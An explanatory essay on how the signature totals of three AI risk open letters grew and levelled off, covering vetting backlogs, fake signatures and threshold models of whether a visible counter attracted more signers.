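# Signature totals on AI risk open letters: how they grew, when they levelled off, and whether they drew in more signers

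## The three letters and what their signature totals count

Between March 2023 and October 2025, two non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, published three open letters about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The pause letter of March 2023 drew tens of thousands of signatures, the extinction statement of May 2023 drew hundreds, and the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 drew on the order of a hundred thousand. How well these totals reflect the number of people who are worried depends on what each one counts, and on whether showing the total to visitors changed how many of them signed.

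The pause letter is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March 2023. It calls on all AI labs to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. If the labs do not agree quickly, it calls on governments to impose a moratorium. The letter is several paragraphs long and also calls for safety protocols audited by outside experts, new regulators, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Anyone could add a name through a form on the page. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the best-known signers.

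Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a 22-word statement. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and proposes no measures. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, wanted to unite experts who disagreed about remedies. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had earlier criticized the pause letter for lacking technical nuance. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, thought the statement appealed to company leaders in large part because its lack of detail left their future options open.

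The Future of Life Institute then published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The institute's newsletter issue *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* gives the release date as 22 October 2025, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) appeared that evening. Elsewhere on the institute's site the statement is dated 22 September, which could mislead anyone plotting signatures from the first day.

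Because the three texts ask for different things, someone whose opinion about AI hasn't changed may sign some and not others. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he signed the extinction and superintelligence statements but had declined to sign the pause letter, which he considered deeply flawed. Altman signed only the extinction statement. In a post reproduced in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says he personally offered the superintelligence statement to the chief executives of all the US frontier AI companies and that none chose to sign. Each letter's total therefore has its own upper limit, which depends on who hears of the letter and who agrees with it, and the wording strongly affects that limit.

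A signature also doesn't mean full agreement. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) concedes that some signers had hedged. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made a related objection to the superintelligence statement. By thezvi's account, he argued that any worked-out version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign". If Ball is right, the total shows how many people agreed with a sentence, but it is much weaker evidence of support for a policy. Tegmark replied that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of vague statements, but it doesn't answer Ball's point about the count.

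### Launch list and open sign-on

Organisers collected names for these letters in two stages. They first gathered a launch list in private, before publication. They then held an open sign-on period, when anyone could add a name through a form.

The private stage is well documented. Staff of the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. According to the institute, the other signers learned of the letter only when someone asked them to sign. The institute meant to keep the letter under embargo until release, but it leaked early and false names got in. The Center for AI Safety showed its one-sentence statement to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. Roose reports that the statement then reached several of the major AI labs,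 where some employees signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's launch release for the superintelligence statement, already named "initial signatories" from Hinton and Bengio to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, with hundreds of others.

The people on the launch list could not see a public total when they decided to sign. They answered a request, often from someone they knew or knew of. They may well have influenced one another, since an engineer who hears from a colleague that Hinton has signed has a strong reason to consider signing too. But that influence comes from hearing privately about a particular name, and it would have been the same if the organisers had never planned to display a number. Anyone looking for an effect of the public total therefore has to exclude the launch list and start from the names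 added later. For the extinction statement, which has a total only in the hundreds, this removes a large share of the signatures.

The launch list also complicates the second stage. Reporters write about the famous names, and their coverage brings people to the page. These visitors see the names and the signature total together, so a rise in signatures on the day after release could be due entirely to the names.

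The rules for signing differed from letter to letter. The form on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* triggers a verification email, and the center warns that names may take a little while to appear. The published list puts almost everyone under "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures", and it consists overwhelmingly of professors, researchers, executives and officials. One commenter under the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics* preferred this to the pause letter's approach, because well-known people are quicker to verify and readers have fewer names to look through. People could sign the superintelligence statement on its main site or through a parallel petition run by Ekō, an online campaign group. On launch day, plex (2025) guessed in *Statement on Superintelligence* that Ekō checked less and protected privacy more, and that its signatures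 went into the same total. The guess about the total was correct. A note beneath the number on the Future of Life Institute's page says it includes 5,000 signatures from Ekō.

### One letter, three correct totals

The running total is the number of signatures that a letter's page displays and updates as people sign. Organisers usually check submissions before counting them. According to a note on one of its open-letter pages, the Future of Life Institute publishes a signature only after the signer has confirmed an email, the entry has passed filters for spam and duplicates, and a member of its data vetting team has reviewed it. Some names also get a "verified" mark, which means that staff have been in direct contact with the person or have found a public declaration of having signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes a shorter procedure for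 its signers, either email confirmation or personal contact.

The vetted total is the number of signatures left after such checks have removed fake, duplicate and unconfirmed entries. An invented example shows how far it can differ from the number of forms submitted. Suppose a letter opens to the public on a Monday and 600 people fill in the form that day, followed by 300 on Tuesday, 100 on Wednesday and 10 on Thursday. Some of them never click the confirmation link in the email. The staff can check and approve 200 names a day, and the page shows only approved names.

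| End of day | Submitted | Confirmed by email | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 600 | 500 | 200 |
| Tuesday | 900 | 780 | 400 |
| Wednesday | 1,000 | 860 | 600 |
| Thursday | 1,010 | 870 | 800 |

On Thursday evening three people could report that the letter has 1,010, 870 or 800 signatures, and all three would be correct.

The columns differ in shape even more than in their final numbers. By Thursday, submissions have reached a plateau, meaning that new signatures per day have fallen to a small fraction of the early rate, here from 600 to 10. But the staff approve exactly 200 names a day, so the published total keeps climbing at that rate, and a visitor watching the page would conclude that support was growing as strongly as ever. On Friday that growth would nearly stop because at most 70 older names would be left to approve, not because public interest had changed that day. If the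 staff later found fakes among the published names and deleted them, the total would fall even though nobody had changed their mind.

Which count to use depends on the question. Submissions come closest to the number of people who decided to sign on a given day, though they include fake entries. To judge whether a total influenced visitors, one needs the figure published on the page when they visited, even if it lagged far behind submissions. Public records of these letters mostly preserve the published figure and seldom show how many entries were still waiting to be added.

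The superintelligence total combines signatures from two sites. If Ekō's checks are lighter, the signatures met two different standards. Anyone who signed on both sites would also count twice unless the organisers compared their lists.

### Why show a number at all

The Future of Life Institute displays signature totals partly out of habit. Its index page, *FLI Open Letters*, shows either a count or the word "Closed" beside every letter, and the counts run from 110 to more than 34,000. If the institute displayed totals only to impress readers, it would probably leave out the 110.

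The institute does use the large totals, though. Its October 2025 newsletter gave the superintelligence total and followed it with "Will you join us?", which treats the number as a reason to sign. A year after the pause letter, Aguirre (2024) cited its more than 30,000 signers in *The Pause Letter* when describing a widespread and fast-growing concern. That use is aimed at people reading about the letter, whether or not they would sign it. The text of the Center for AI Safety's page consists of the statement, the names and the form, with no total. Comparing its statement's growth with that of the institute's letters would not isolate the effect of a counter, because the organiser, the wording and the kind of signer differ too.

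The extinction and superintelligence statements also have a more specific stated purpose, worded almost identically. The Center for AI Safety wants its extinction statement to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who take the most severe risks seriously. The Future of Life Institute wants its superintelligence statement to do the same for those "who oppose a rush to superintelligence". The pause letter contains no such sentence.

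Common knowledge, in the technical sense, is a state in which everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that they know it, and so on. Suppose the lift in a block of flats keeps breaking down, and every tenant would withhold the service charge in protest, but only if the rest did too. If the caretaker privately tells each tenant that all the others feel the same way, everyone knows the fact. But a tenant does not know whether her neighbours have heard it too, so she cannot be sure that they will act, and she pays. If the caretaker instead says this aloud at a tenants' meeting, each tenant hears it and sees the others hearing it, which removes that doubt.

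Hendrycks told Roose of a "very common misconception", even among people who work on AI, that only a handful of them feared catastrophe. He said many would express that fear in private. A public list can correct the misconception, and visitors to the page know that other visitors see the same names. People who never open the page have to rely on news coverage.

Both organisers speak of experts and public figures. A visitor can learn very little about how many experts agree from a counter that mixes a few thousand specialists with a far larger number of other people. The list of names is more useful for that. Even the names may not be enough for people who risk something by signing. Tegmark writes that someone at a leading AI company would have signed the superintelligence statement but feared the professional consequences. He invited people in that position to email him a promise to sign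 if some number of colleagues did, say five or ten. The number of signers at their own company is what matters to them, and no public total shows it.

The remaining group, which is much larger, came to the page during open sign-on and saw the total so far. Some people may have signed because they saw the total, when they would otherwise have closed the page. The total may have levelled off because most people who had heard of the letter and agreed with it had already signed. Or the counter may have had no effect and the total may not have reached any such limit, rising while the letter was in the news and slowing when coverage faded, as it would have with the counter hidden.

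## How a visible total could raise or lower participation

People often join something because others have already joined. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gave this idea a simple mathematical form. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others the person must see taking part before joining, the point at which the benefits of joining, as the person sees them, begin to exceed the drawbacks. The model applies to any choice between two options in which the benefits or drawbacks to each person depend on how many others choose the same way. The paper's main example is riots, but it also lists strikes, voting, the spread of birth control in Korean villages and walking out of a dull lecture.

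### Thresholds in a crowd and on a web page

Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person will join. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone. Another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

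Granovetter then makes one change, replacing the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The window breaks as before, but now nobody is willing to join a lone rioter. The riot ends with one participant, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

To write this down, let r(t) be the proportion of the crowd that has joined by step t, and let F(x) be the proportion whose threshold is x or lower. At the next step, everyone whose threshold is no higher than r(t) will have joined, so

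r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

Participation stops growing when r = F(r), because a further step would add nobody. In the original crowd, F(0) is 0.01 and F(0.01) is 0.02, and each step adds one more person until everyone has joined. In the changed crowd, F(0) and F(0.01) are both 0.01, so the process stops at 0.01. Full participation also satisfies the equation in the changed crowd, but that crowd never reaches it unaided.

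Now suppose the 100 people are potential signers of a letter who check its page every morning, and each signs once the running total reaches their threshold. The total climbs to 100 with the original thresholds but stays at 1 with the changed ones, in which case a visitor would reasonably conclude that hardly anyone cares. But suppose the organisers had persuaded one of the two people with threshold 2 to sign before publication. The page would show 2 once the person with threshold 0 signed. The other person with threshold 2 would then sign, followed by the person with threshold 3, and so on until all 100 had signed. So in this model, the names on a launch list can lead many more people to sign.

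Granovetter built that example to be fragile, but a more ordinary spread of thresholds can behave similarly. He also took 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds lay close to the average, only a handful of people joined. As the thresholds spread out around the same average, the final number rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. If letters work like this, two with equally sympathetic audiences could finish with very different totals.

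Unlike the people in the square, who keep watching, most visitors probably open a letter's page only once. Someone with a threshold of 5,000 who sees a total of 3,000 will leave without signing and may never learn that the total later passed 30,000. A slow start could therefore lose signatures permanently. Thresholds are also likely to be coarse. Granovetter allows that people may be unable to tell 15% from 20%, and a visitor to a letter may notice little more than whether the total is in the hundreds or the tens of thousands.

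Some participants also have more influence than others. In another of Granovetter's examples, a man with a threshold of 50% sees that 48 of 100 people have joined. Fifteen of his 20 friends are among them, and if each friend counts twice, he perceives the proportion as 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so he joins. A signer who recognises several names on a letter may likewise be reacting mostly to those names rather than to the total.

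### Reasons a large number might persuade

A threshold describes when someone joins, but not why. One possible reason is that people take earlier signatures as evidence that the cause is sound. *The Spread of Innovations through Social Learning* (Young, 2005) models people who adopt a new product only when the actions and experience of earlier adopters outweigh their own prior doubts. A visitor who is unsure whether advanced AI is dangerous might treat 30,000 signatures the same way, assuming that so many people would not all have signed without reason.

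How much a signature total should persuade a potential signer depends on who signed and why. If most signers would sign any warning about technology, she learns little from their signing this one. *Collective Action with Uncertain Payoffs* reaches a related result in a model of protest, where a citizen who is too willing to revolt reduces other people's incentive to revolt. The total is also weaker evidence if many signers were themselves persuaded by it, because it then includes people who added no judgement of their own.

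A large total may instead make signing safer for people whose careers are at risk. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argues that the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised even their own leaders because people who privately dislike a government hide it for as long as the opposition looks weak. Each person weighs the rewards and punishments for a public stand (reputation) against the discomfort of professing a view they do not hold (integrity). As the opposition's expected support grows, joining it becomes safer, and people with weaker private convictions begin to join too.

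Expectations about support can raise or lower actual support. In one of Kuran's cases, support for the opposition is stable at either zero or 80%, with a tipping point at 50%. If people expect 60%, support grows to 80%. If they expect 40%, fewer than that come forward, so expectations drop and support falls to zero. Similarly, an AI researcher who believes that half the field is privately worried could see a disappointing total and decide that signing is riskier than it had seemed.

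The comparison with revolutions has limits. Signers seldom withdraw their names, so a letter's total rarely falls as support does in Kuran's model. Most visitors also risk far less, since they have no employer to fear. For the AI company employees whom Tegmark had in mind, their colleagues' signatures are the ones that matter.

Common knowledge, the organisers' stated aim, matters most when each person wants to act only if others do too, as with the tenants and the broken lift. Chwe (2001) argues in *Rational Ritual* that rallies, ceremonies and other public events help people solve these coordination problems. A public signature total could work in the same way.

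But someone who loses nothing by signing a letter alone has little need to coordinate, and can sign regardless of what others know. Common knowledge should matter more for researchers worried about their jobs, or for later and riskier steps such as speaking out at work. The total could achieve the organisers' stated purpose by making those steps easier, even if it recruited no extra signers.

### Reasons it might deter

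Chwe separates coordination problems from free rider problems, in which each person prefers to leave the effort to others no matter how many take part. The economist Mancur Olson made free riding central to the study of groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a pause in AI training reduced danger, it would also protect people who had never signed. A sympathetic visitor could therefore leave signing to others, and a large total makes this more tempting if it leads the visitor to think the letter will succeed anyway.

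Free riding probably matters little when signing takes a minute, because not signing saves so little effort. It should matter more for pledges that cost money or put a job at risk. In Kuran's model, each person's influence on events is negligible, but people take sides anyway because of reputation and integrity. This may explain why people sign even though one signature hardly changes the outcome. Someone who signs to be honest about a fear still has that reason after 30,000 others have signed.

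A visitor who is willing to make the effort may also feel that it would be wasted. The 101st signature raises the total by 1%, but the 30,001st raises it by only about 0.003%. If people judge their contribution by that percentage, signing becomes less attractive as the total grows, even to those who care a great deal about the cause.

A total can also look small compared with what visitors expected. Two thousand signatures might impress readers of a letter about a local library, but a visitor who has just heard about an AI letter on the television news may expect far more and see the same number as a sign of failure. It is therefore hard to predict whether showing a given total will help.

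The same visitor may react in both ways, depending on the total. Granovetter describes someone choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar town, who avoids a nearly empty one as a bad sign and a packed one because of the wait. A professor might decline to be the third name on a letter, agree to be the fiftieth, and see no point in being the fifty-thousandth. The simple threshold model does not cover such a person, since it assumes that someone who would join at one level of participation would also join at every higher one. Across all visitors, encouragement and deterrence could roughly cancel, so the average effect could be small even if the total strongly affects particular people.

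### Growth with no effect from the number

The total may also have no effect. Granovetter borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people in a street seem to coordinate when they put up their umbrellas at the same time, but each is only responding to the rain. News coverage of an open letter could likewise lead many people to sign at about the same time.

Suppose that many people hear of a letter on the day it appears, fewer the next day, and fewer again the day after. Suppose also that a fixed share of those who visit the page sign, whatever total they see there. If visits per day decline exponentially, the total follows

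N(t) = L(1 − exp(−t/T)).

Here t is the number of days since publication, N(t) is the total after t days, and L is the final total. T is the decay time in days, and every T days, daily visits fall to about 37% of their earlier level. The expression exp(−t/T) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −t/T. It starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0, so N(t) starts at 0 and rises towards L.

In an invented example, a page initially draws 40,000 visitors a day, 5% of visitors sign, and T is 5 days. The initial signing rate is 2,000 a day, and the final total L is that rate multiplied by T, or 10,000. After one day the formula gives 10,000 × (1 − exp(−0.2)), or about 1,813 signatures. The total is 6,321 after 5 days, 8,647 after 10 days, and 9,817 after 20 days. Only about 300 people sign on the tenth day. By then the total is close to a plateau because fewer people visit the page, though 5% of visitors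 still sign.

Some evidence supports the exponential form. *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (2016) examined views of Wikipedia articles about aircraft crashes and found that views declined exponentially after the initial surge. The rate of decline did not depend on how many people had died. By analogy, a letter on a graver subject might draw a bigger audience without holding it for longer. But *Novelty and Collective Attention* (Wu and Huberman, 2007) followed a million users of a news-sharing site and found that attention faded more slowly than an exponential. If letters behave like those news stories, signatures should keep arriving for longer than the exponential form implies.

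### Why the curve cannot settle it

In Granovetter's model, well-spread thresholds usually produce an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow while only people with the lowest thresholds sign, speeds up as the total passes more people's thresholds, and flattens when few are left to persuade. A gap in the thresholds stops growth early. If large totals deter people, growth slows as the total rises, even when just as many visitors keep coming. With attention decay alone, growth is fastest at the start, and each day's new signatures are a constant fraction of the previous day's, about 82% in the example above.

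These shapes are hard to tell apart once realistic variations are allowed for. If most thresholds are near zero, Granovetter's model also produces the steep start expected from attention decay. Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2017) argue in *Rapid rise and decay in petition signing* that online petitions have many potential signers with such low thresholds because signing takes so little effort. They describe petition growth with a formula in which each signature brings in others at a rate that fades with time. That feedback could come entirely from signers sharing a link, with no effect from the displayed number.

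A slow start followed by rapid growth is also ambiguous. It would count against the simple attention formula, but a letter that got little notice until a television programme covered it would show the same pattern. Chan, Lai and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Message or the Messenger?* that mass-media broadcasts can also produce the S-curve, which researchers have often read as a sign of social contagion.

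Researchers who study how customs spread have a similar dispute about a different S-shaped curve, which plots how likely people are to copy a majority against the size of that majority. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, produced the curve in simulations where individuals had no special tendency to follow majorities. A reply, *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, disputes that this happens under reasonable conditions, but still calls population-level curves "a somewhat crude tool" for studying individuals' strategies.

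A letter's new signatures on any day equal the number of visitors multiplied by the share of them who sign. The growth curve records only the product, so it can't show on its own whether a change came from the number of visitors or the share who signed. In the invented example, about 1,813 people signed on the first day and 300 on the tenth, and each row of this table accounts for both figures.

| Effect of the total on visitors | Visitors, day 1 | Share who sign, day 1 | Visitors, day 10 | Share who sign, day 10 |
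|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36,260 | 5% | 6,000 | 5% |
| Deters them | 40,000 | 4.53% | 40,000 | 0.75% |
| Encourages them | 36,260 | 5% | 3,000 | 10% |

The agreement extends beyond those two days. In the row where the total deters people, the page could draw a steady 40,000 visitors a day, with the share who sign falling in a straight line from 5% to zero as the total, N, approaches 10,000. New signatures would then arrive at a rate of 40,000 × 0.05 × (1 − N/10,000) a day, or (10,000 − N)/5. Starting from zero, the total after t days would be N(t) = 10,000(1 − exp(−t/5)), the same curve that attention decay produced. In the row where the total encourages people, a faster fall in visits could also produce this curve. Even a perfect fit to a letter's real counts, such as those for the Statement on Superintelligence, would therefore leave the effect of the total unknown.

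### Evidence that could settle it

Visitor records would help, because dividing each day's signatures by that day's visitors gives the share who signed. But keen supporters tend to hear about a letter early, so the share could fall over time even if nobody noticed the total.

Interviews have a related weakness. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed experts who had signed the pause letter early. Early signers can explain what worried them about AI, but they had the least opportunity to see a large total. Such interviews also leave out people who viewed the letter but didn't sign it.

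Random assignment best isolates the effect of a visible total. A site could randomly show the total to some visitors and hide it from others, or show different numbers to different visitors. The groups would arrive on the same days after the same news, so a difference in signing larger than chance would explain must come from what the page displayed. Experimenters have run such tests on petitions. The numbers need to be realistic, since the effect of 50 signatures may differ from that of 50,000.

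Without an experiment, the next best evidence is a sudden change to the display. If organisers hid the counter one afternoon and the share of visitors who signed dropped within the hour, fading news coverage would be an unlikely explanation. A vetting backlog could also help, because the published total stalls or lags while people keep submitting their names. Researchers would need the time of every submission and a record of what the page displayed at that moment.

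A stated target offers another way to test whether the total affects signing. If a petition needs 100,000 signatures for an official response and signing speeds up at 95,000, or slows just after the target, a smooth decline in attention cannot explain the change. Chan and colleagues saw such a slowdown on the White House petition site and took it as a sign that people attend to context. A rise before the target could still come from extra publicity, because organisers may send reminders and reporters may write about the petition as it gets close. A target also gives the last few signatures a special value, so a jump near one would show little about whether a visible total draws signers to an open letter with no target.

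## The 2023 pause letter: a count held back by vetting

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, but the reference site ProCon gives its publication date as 29 March. A growth curve that starts from the printed date would therefore begin with a week in which the public had hardly any chance to sign. By the time most people heard of the letter, its total was already in four figures. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported more than 1,100 signers in a story that went online at 6:34 a.m. New York time on 29 March. Gairola (2023), in *Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Pinterest Founder Sign Open Letter To Pause Trials*, gave an exact count of 1,125 the same day.

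Much of that early total came from the launch list. According to Struckman and Kupiec, the Future of Life Institute had personally approached researchers and people in industry weeks before publication, and hundreds of them signed.

### False names and a frozen list

After the embargoed letter leaked on social media, anyone who found it could evidently add any name. In *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Gorrell describes seeing the names of Sam Altman and Bill Gates at the top of the list before the embargo ended. Altman's name was particularly surprising because he would have been calling on his own company to stop training its next model.

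Gorrell emailed the institute about this. Anthony Aguirre, then its vice-president, replied that both signatures were fake and that staff had removed them and tightened the vetting as soon as they found out. His reply implies that at least some names were posted before they were checked. The tighter vetting didn't work immediately. After the embargo ended and the letter spread on Twitter, Altman's name appeared again, and the rapper Ja Rule's appeared near the top. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, denied on Twitter that he had signed. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* adds that other supposed signers complained that their names had been listed without their consent.

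Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell privately that the signature list was "basically impossible to vet" and that they trusted none of it. Journalists started checking the famous names individually. A Reuters reporter confirmed that Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, had signed, and Max Tegmark vouched for the signatures of Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The institute also confirmed signers to Vice.

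Staff then stopped adding names to the page. When the list stood at just over 1,100, they put a notice above it: "we are still collecting signatures but pausing their appearance on the letter". They said that vetting had fallen behind because of high demand, and that they had directly verified the names near the top. The notice did not mention fake signatures, but the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) acknowledged that people had added names maliciously before the institute was ready to publish widely. The FAQs also gave assurance only that the signatures at the top of the list were genuine.

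### Thirty thousand signatures, 1,800 on the page

The freeze must have been either brief or partial, because the published total kept rising. ProCon gives 1,380 signatures by 30 March, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gives more than 1,800 by Friday 31 March. Yet the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* issue dated that same Friday (Akhil, 2023) invites readers to join "over 30,000 other concerned individuals" who had signed, nearly 17 times the Reuters figure. The simplest explanation is that Reuters used the published total, while the institute counted every signature submitted.

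Akhil's issue of the newsletter is dated 31 March and most likely went out at the end of March or in the first days of April. It has no news from April, and for policy proposals it refers readers to the letter itself, not to the policy paper that the institute published on 12 April. The printed date alone is not reliable evidence, because the next issue, by Jones (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, is also dated 31 March but links to a podcast interview with Tegmark from 13 April.

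The institute's FAQ page also suggests that more people had signed than the published list showed. Staff wrote there that over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors had signed. Together, those groups would far exceed the roughly 1,800 names on the list unless nearly all the professors were also chief executives. But the institute kept updating the page after 31 March, so the figures may be from later.

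Two counts from May also disagree. The Science Surf blog post *Call for an AI moratorium* (2023), whose author had signed the letter, gives 30,000 signatures by 5 May. Struckman and Kupiec, in a paper from June, write that the letter drew over 50,000 in less than two months. They don't say whether that number came from the letter's page or from the institute's staff. Both counts could be right if the blogger used the published total and Struckman and Kupiec used the submitted one. In that case, about 20,000 signatures were either still waiting to be checked or had failed the checks.

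That would also explain why the institute did not later advertise 50,000. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) put the total at more than 30,000, as did The Guardian (2023) that day. Aguirre used the same figure on the letter's first anniversary. The 50,000 figure may simply have been a mistake. The later entries in this table come from the letter's page and the institute's index of letters.

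| Date | Signatures | Source | Probable type of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | 1,125 | Gairola | Published |
| 30 March 2023 | 1,380 | ProCon | Published |
| 31 March 2023 | Over 1,800 | Reuters | Published |
| 31 March 2023 or soon after | Over 30,000 | Akhil | Submitted |
| 5 May 2023 | 30,000 | Science Surf | Published, but uncertain |
| By late May 2023 | Over 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec | Submitted, but uncertain |
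| 21 September 2023 | More than 30,000 | Future of Life Institute | Published |
| 22 March 2024 | More than 30,000 | Aguirre | Published |
| 23 February 2026 | 33,705 | Future of Life Institute | Published |
| 30 May 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute | Published |
| 3 August 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute | Published |

There is no count from the page in April 2023, when most of the published growth seems to have happened. To get from 1,800 on 31 March to 30,000 on 5 May, staff would have had to publish about 800 names a day, roughly twice as many as they added on 31 March. The total could therefore have been rising by hundreds a day in mid-April as staff worked through names from March.

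Submissions had probably slowed by then. They passed 30,000 within days of the release, or two weeks at most. If they reached 50,000 in late May, they averaged only around 400 a day in between. The published total levelled off later but just as clearly, rising by about 3,700 from 5 May 2023 to 23 February 2026, or fewer than four signatures a day.

News readers often saw a much older number. In July 2023, Fortune still described the letter as the work of 1,100 prominent technologists and researchers. That was a reasonable description of the launch, but readers who went from such an article to the letter's page might have been surprised to find a total more than 25 times as large.

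### The missing 1,895 signatures

Between 23 February and 30 May 2026, the total on the institute's site fell from 33,705 to 31,810 signatures (down 1,895, or 5.6%). The institute gives no explanation on the letter's page or in its index of letters. Staff may have deleted duplicates or fakes that earlier checks had missed, or the website may have started counting differently. Signers can also write in to correct or dispute an entry, but it seems unlikely that nearly 2,000 of them did so in that time, three years after the letter came out.

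The figure for 3 August is exactly the same as the one for 30 May, 65 days earlier, although the page still had a working invitation to sign. At the earlier average of just under four a day, more than 200 new names would have appeared. It is more likely that the institute had stopped updating the number or adding names than that additions and deletions cancelled out. If so, a flat total in 2026 is not evidence of whether people still wanted to sign.

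### The freeze as an accidental test

If the date on Akhil's newsletter is roughly right, about 30,000 people signed the letter while its page showed fewer than 2,000 names. In Granovetter's terms, those signers did not include anyone who needed to see 5,000 or 10,000 other names first. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that a large visible number drove the letter's early growth. The evidence would be weaker if the newsletter went out in the second week of April, because some of the 30,000 would then have seen a higher total.

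Nobody can tell from the totals whether the displayed number affected signing, because there was no second page showing a different number for comparison. A total of 1,100 may have impressed many visitors, especially with Musk and Bengio at the top of the list, and the letter might have drawn even more signatures if the page had shown 30,000 from the start.

The freeze was a poor experiment for other reasons too. The notice cited high demand, which still gave visitors social information (a sense of how many others had taken part), and a vague phrase may attract more signers than an exact 1,100. News of the fake signatures was spreading at the same time, and it could have put off people who no longer trusted the list or didn't want their names next to Ja Rule's. The list of names froze along with the count, so either could equally have caused a change in signing. News coverage was also changing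 by the hour.

The times when staff added names again would be more useful. Suppose they published a batch of 400 at noon, taking the total from 1,400 to 1,800. The news would be almost the same at 11:45 and 12:15, so researchers could compare the share of visitors who signed just before and just after the update. The famous, verified names stayed at the top of the page, and a batch of unknown signers would have changed little except the total and the length of the list.

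One batch would not be enough, though. If about 5% of visitors normally signed and a higher total raised this to 5.5%, then to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need roughly 31,000 visitors before the updates and another 31,000 after them. They could reach that by combining many batches, since 30,000 signatures at a 5% signing rate would imply 600,000 visits. But many of those visits came in the first days, before staff had published most of the names. An increase of 400 is also a much larger relative change at 1,400 than at 25,000, so the early batches would be the most useful, and there would be few of them.

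To study the counter's effect, researchers would need submission times, a log of what the page displayed, and the number of visitors each minute. The institute has not put such records on the letter's page. If it kept them, researchers could learn far more from them than from the dated totals.

### What early signers said about their reasons

Struckman and Kupiec, who were students at MIT, sent 143 emails to the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly every early signer connected to MIT. Thirty-seven people took part, about a quarter of those contacted. The students interviewed 21 signers and sent online questionnaires to people who had no time for an interview. The participants came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. The students acknowledge that the sample was small and biased.

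Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signer had expected one. Tegmark later told The Guardian that he had not expected the letter to stop companies from working towards more powerful models. The signers did not necessarily agree with the text, either. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer admitted not having read all of it.

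They mainly wanted attention for a problem that worried them, though they disagreed about what the problem was. Many were more concerned about misinformation, lost jobs or the power of large companies than about extinction. Some hoped to reach the AI companies. Peter Reiner, who studies neuroethics at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave firms some cover for being cautious. Others hoped that regulators would move faster or that the public would take more notice. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the institute, said in the institute's six-month article that he and others also wanted to see how people would respond.

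The interviews contain only hints about whether other signers mattered. The longer questionnaire had 20 items, including how people first heard of the letter and why they decided to sign, but none covered whether the number or names of other signers influenced them. If most participants didn't mention this, that is only weak evidence that it played no part.

Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but saw that "given the main signatories" it could have a public impact. That made his own signature seem more worthwhile. Vardi was also interested in who had signed, and valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

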